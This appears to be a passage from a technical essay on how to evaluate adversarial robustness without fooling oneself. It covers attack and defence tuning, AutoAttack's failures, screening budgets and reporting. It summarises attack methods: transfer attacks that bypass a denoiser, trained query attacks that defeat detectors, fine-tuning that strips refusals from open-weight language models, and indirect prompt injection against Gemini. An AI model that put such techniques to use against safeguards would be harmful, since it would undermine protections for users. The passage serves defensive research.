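Suppose 200 configurations all have a true robust accuracy of 45% and the attack misses nothing. With 1,000 images, the standard error is about 1.6 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 200 scores would average about 49.3%, and the winner would score about 45% on new images. Using the same images for every configuration makes the errors similar, so the real inflation is smaller. Now suppose one more configuration has a true accuracy of 40% and an obscurity of 12 points. It scores about 52% on both the validation and the test images, and only an attack with different weaknesses can reveal the 12-point overestimate.

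Carlini and colleagues similarly warn that testing an adversarially trained model with the attack used in training is likely to overestimate its robustness. This holds even if that attack was once the strongest known, because the developer has since tuned the defence against it.

Tuning an attack has the reverse problem, since its settings can overfit the models used for tuning. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) develops an attack that changes only a few pixels, and compares nine settings on 500 ImageNet images and two models. On those images, the best setting beat the earlier version by 3.2 and 1.8 points. On new images, the gains against the same two models were 2.3 and 2.8 points, no smaller on average. Against three models outside the comparison, the gains were only 0.9 to 1.6 points. Those models differ in other ways too, but this pattern is what one would expect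 if the settings had partly fitted the two models rather than the images.

### Models that beat AutoAttack by accident

Ordinary training can produce a model that exploits a strong attack's weaknesses. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) put a small denoiser in front of a frozen classifier. They then adversarially trained the denoiser for at most one epoch, with a learning rate of around one millionth. The denoiser was fully differentiable and hardly changed the image, yet it made gradient attacks nearly useless. The recipe worked every time on three datasets, so a search over learning rates and training lengths could find it by chance.

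To get around the front end, Boytsov and colleagues made adversarial examples on the classifier alone and transferred them to the full model. They also tested a randomised version, which picks one of three such models for every query. These are their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, for classifiers that had themselves been through adversarial training at different budgets:

| Training budget | One model, AutoAttack | One model, transfer | Random choice of three, AutoAttack | Random choice of three, transfer |
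|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 41.0% | 15.2% | 90.8% | 18.2% |
| 4/255 | 56.4% | 32.6% | 89.0% | 35.6% |
| 8/255 | 60.8% | 43.6% | 80.2% | 45.2% |

AutoAttack overestimated the single models' robustness by at least 17 to 26 points but ranked them correctly. It reversed the ranking for the randomised version, so a developer who used it to choose the training budget would pick 2/255 and lose 27 points under the transfer attack.

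RobustBench does not accept randomised models, but a developer working alone may not know why. Boytsov and colleagues admit they hadn't known AutoAttack could fail on such models, and describe the software's warning as easy to miss.

### What a weak attack leaves undiscovered

None of this makes a weak attack safer for tuning. It misses more adversarial examples, so a configuration can more easily score well without being robust. In the TRADES example with β = 1 and β = 3, choosing by PGD-10 lost 18 points that running AutoAttack once on each model would have saved.

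A developer can also spend a tuning run on a method that could never have worked. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who download an open-weight language model and fine-tune it until it stops refusing harmful requests. They tuned two defences against a weakened version of this attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. They then searched again for the best settings of both the weakened and the full attack.

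Tuning a defence called Booster on Qwen3-8B lowered the harmfulness score under the weakened attack from 0.56 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the full attack, every defence scored at least 0.82, tuned or not. The improvement was real against a limited attacker, since it held up under a new search for attack settings. But one run of the full attack at the start would have shown that the defence's main problem was not its settings. Hossain and colleagues did not tune against the full attack, so nobody knows whether that would have found a setting that works.

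Carlini and colleagues advise the inventors of a defence to take the attacker's role fully once the design is finished, and to try as hard as they can to break it. People who have spent months on a defence are quick to credit it when an attack fails, although the cause is often a mistake in the attack. This advice does not rule out strong attacks before the design is finished.

Inventors are also poor final judges of their own defences. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences whose inventors had already tried to attack them adaptively. Carlini and colleagues ask inventors to release their code and trained models so that outsiders can attack the defences too. Without these, outsiders must first rebuild the defences. In their 2018 study of obfuscated gradients, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner spent five times as long rebuilding defences as evaluating them. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues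 counted only one paper re-evaluating defences for every ten that proposed them.

### Training the attack and the defence together

A developer can let the attack improve along with the defence instead of choosing between a weak and a strong attack. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) does this for attackers who can only submit images and see the predicted label. The defence looks for queries that resemble an attack in progress and answers them with the second most likely class. The paper uses reinforcement learning to tune the attack's settings and the defence's detection threshold in turn.

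They used two attacks, BAGS and HSJA, and counted how many of 100 attempts on a CIFAR-10 model succeeded within 5,000 queries:

| Attack | Defence | BAGS | HSJA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 5% | 100% |
| Standard | Threshold set by hand | 0% | 7% |
| Trained against this defence | Threshold set by hand | 93% | 85% |
| Standard | Trained against this attack | 0% | 0% |
| Trained against this defence | The trained defence, now fixed | 30% | 2% |
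| The trained attack, now fixed | Trained again | 0% | 0% |

A developer who had stopped at the second row would have thought the hand-set threshold nearly perfect. Training the attack and defence together also produced a better defence. HSJA's best result against it was 23%, compared with 78% for a trained HSJA against Blacklight, an earlier defence of the same general kind.

The last row is still a score under an attack used for tuning. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also tested the final defence against OARS, an adaptive attack by other researchers. The HSJA version of OARS succeeded 50% of the time. All the tests used images held out from training, so testing on new images alone would not have revealed this weakness. Retraining the defence against OARS reduced the success rate to 5%, but it also made OARS a tuning attack. However, the BAGS version of OARS never succeeded, and neither version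 succeeded on MNIST.

Training the attack and the defence in turn can also lead to cycles. *Machine vs Machine* (2017) found that a defence trained this way can be very effective against the attack just before it but not necessarily against earlier ones. A developer who trains both should keep the old attacks and test each new defence against all of them.

### Screening first, then a strong re-test

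A practical compromise is to screen every configuration with a weak attack, re-test the best few with a strong one on validation images, and then test the chosen model on untouched test images with an attack not used in either earlier stage. Yao and colleagues used the same idea, called successive halving, to search for attacks, and Mendes and colleagues' optimiser is a more flexible form of it.

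For 200 configurations and five finalists, with AutoAttack's average of 1,322 gradient evaluations and 5,344 forward passes per image from earlier, the budget might look like this:

| Stage | Models | Images per model | Gradient evaluations | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening with PGD-10 | 200 | 1,000 | 2.0 million | 2.0 million |
| Square Attack, 500 queries | 200 | 100 | 0 | up to 10 million |
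| AutoAttack on the finalists | 5 | 1,000 | 6.6 million | 27 million |
| AutoAttack on the test set | 1 | 10,000 | 13 million | 53 million |
| Adaptive attack, 10 restarts of 1,000 steps | 1 | 1,000 | up to 10 million | up to 10 million |

The first three rows cover the runs used to choose a configuration, and they total 8.6 million gradient evaluations. Running AutoAttack on all 200 configurations would take 264 million, about 31 times as many. The small Square Attack test is meant to catch configurations whose gradients are useless.

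Screening can still discard the best configuration. Suppose these invented scores are the six highest under PGD-10:

| Configuration | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55.0% | 38.0% | 17.0 |
| B | 54.5% | 40.5% | 14.0 |
| C | 54.0% | 47.0% | 7.0 |
| D | 53.5% | 46.0% | 7.5 |
| E | 53.0% | 45.5% | 7.5 |
| F | 52.0% | 49.0% | 3.0 |

With five finalists, the developer picks C and never tests F, which is 2 points better. Without the re-test, the developer would have picked A and lost 11 points.

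To be certain that nothing beats C, the developer would have to run AutoAttack on every configuration that scored above 47% under PGD-10. If 60 of the 200 did, that means 55 more runs and another 73 million gradient evaluations. The finalists' gaps are a biased sample, because the finalists were chosen for their high PGD-10 scores, which large gaps help to produce. It would therefore be risky to assume that every gap is at least 7 points, the smallest among the finalists, and stop because F could then reach at most 45%. Running AutoAttack on ten rejected configurations picked at random would give a fairer sample of the gaps and take 13 million gradient evaluations. The developer could also take the best configuration from each of several parts of the search, such as each value of β, instead of the top five overall.

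The screening attack also has to match the threat model. Zimmer and Karame found that opposite learning rates help against transfer and query-based attacks, so screening with only one of them can reject every setting that resists the other.

The size of the re-test needn't depend only on the number of finalists. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object that AutoAttack runs the same fixed procedure regardless of the user's compute budget and doesn't show how close its result is to the worst case. They built sets of attacks at three nested budgets, so a developer could start with the smallest and continue only where two finalists are close. Under an ℓ2 limit, the smallest set, with 4,000 forward and backward passes per image, matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 models not used to build it. Under an ℓ∞ limit, none of the sets did so on more than 10 of the 13.

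Scionis and colleagues estimate the distance to the worst case by comparing each set with their whole pool of attacks, so the estimate leaves out anything that the whole pool misses. They also found that rankings depend heavily on the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved at least five places under ℓ2 when the budget changed, so finalists chosen at one budget may be the wrong ones for another.

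In the last stage, the attacker should know the finished defence and optimise against it directly. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) treats fixed attacks only as a useful baseline, because a capable attacker will search for attacks that work against the deployed defence. In image classification, *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) tested a range of defences that run an optimisation on each input, using attacks tailored to each defence. None of the defences was significantly more robust than an ordinary fixed model, and some weakened the model they were meant to protect.

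If the final attack breaks the model and the developer repairs it, that attack has become part of tuning, and the developer needs a new one to test the repaired model. Few developers can keep inventing attacks, which is a good practical reason to have outsiders run the final test.

### Does a public attack become a target?

Croce and colleagues, who organise RobustBench, expected that new defences might adapt too closely to AutoAttack, and they invite adaptive evaluations partly to prevent this. They also suspect that some attacks may have overfitted to two defences, Mądry and colleagues' model and TRADES, because researchers tested so many new attacks on them.

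Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, make a different complaint. They call AutoAttack at 8/255 unrealistically strong and worry that such a benchmark holds back methods that would be useful in practice. They attacked an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and trained a simple detector to recognise attacked images by their frequency patterns:

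| Attack | Success without the detector | Attacked images the detector missed |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.3% | 0.0% |
| AutoAttack | 100% | 0.0% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 53.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 42.7% |

DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner search for the smallest change that works, while PGD and most of AutoAttack do not minimise the change within the budget. Lorenz and colleagues report that AutoAttack remained easy to detect at lower budgets.

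These results are better evidence that AutoAttack is weak against detectors than that it is too strong. AutoAttack is not designed to avoid detection, and DeepFool found much less conspicuous adversarial examples, although it did not work under the same ℓ∞ limit. Carlini and colleagues see very little use in testing a defence against an attacker who is unaware of it.

The detector is also the clearest example of a defence fitted to AutoAttack. *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021), an earlier paper from the same group, proposed it as an alternative to adversarial training and reported detection rates of 100% on CIFAR-10 and 99.3% on ImageNet. A developer who compared defences by their AutoAttack results would rank the detector far above any adversarially trained model.

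The leading adversarially trained models show little sign of such fitting. For the top three CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench in 2021, adding another attack, MultiTargeted, lowered accuracy by at most 0.06 points. This is a mild test because MultiTargeted resembles one of AutoAttack's components, but the result agrees with those of Yao and colleagues' automated search. The large failures involve detectors, randomness or extra components in front of the classifier.

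### What a paper should report

Readers can't judge a final score without knowing how the developer arrived at it. A paper should report the attack used at each stage, its steps, restarts, step size and loss, and the images it ran on. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to report every attack setting and explain how they chose it, because the explanation shows how far they adapted the attack to the defence. Carlini and colleagues also prefer a short table of varied, well-tuned attacks to a long one of near-duplicates.

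The more configurations a search compares, the more chance inflates the best score. With independent errors and 1,000 images, the best of five equally good configurations scores about 1.8 points too high on average, and the best of 200 about 4.3 points. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* is a good example of how to report a search, because it gives the number of settings compared on ImageNet, the images and models used to compare them, and the gains on both the selection and the evaluation images.

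Papers should also give the overestimation gap for a sample of rejected configurations, because the winner's gap alone can't show whether the screening kept a configuration close to the best. It probably did if the gaps all lie between 4 and 6 points, but it may not have if they range from 3 to 17, as in the invented example. Releasing a few rejected models would let outsiders check this, as long as the paper also releases the exact model behind its main result, which didn't happen with adversarial logit pairing.

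Some errors have nothing to do with the attack. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) tested a guardrail, a component meant to make a language model refuse harmful requests, with the same attack, prompts and judge throughout. The guardrail's benefit was statistically significant in three of four comparisons or in none, depending only on which text filled one of its internal fields. A stronger attack would not have exposed the problem, so a paper also has to state what information the defence could read during the test.
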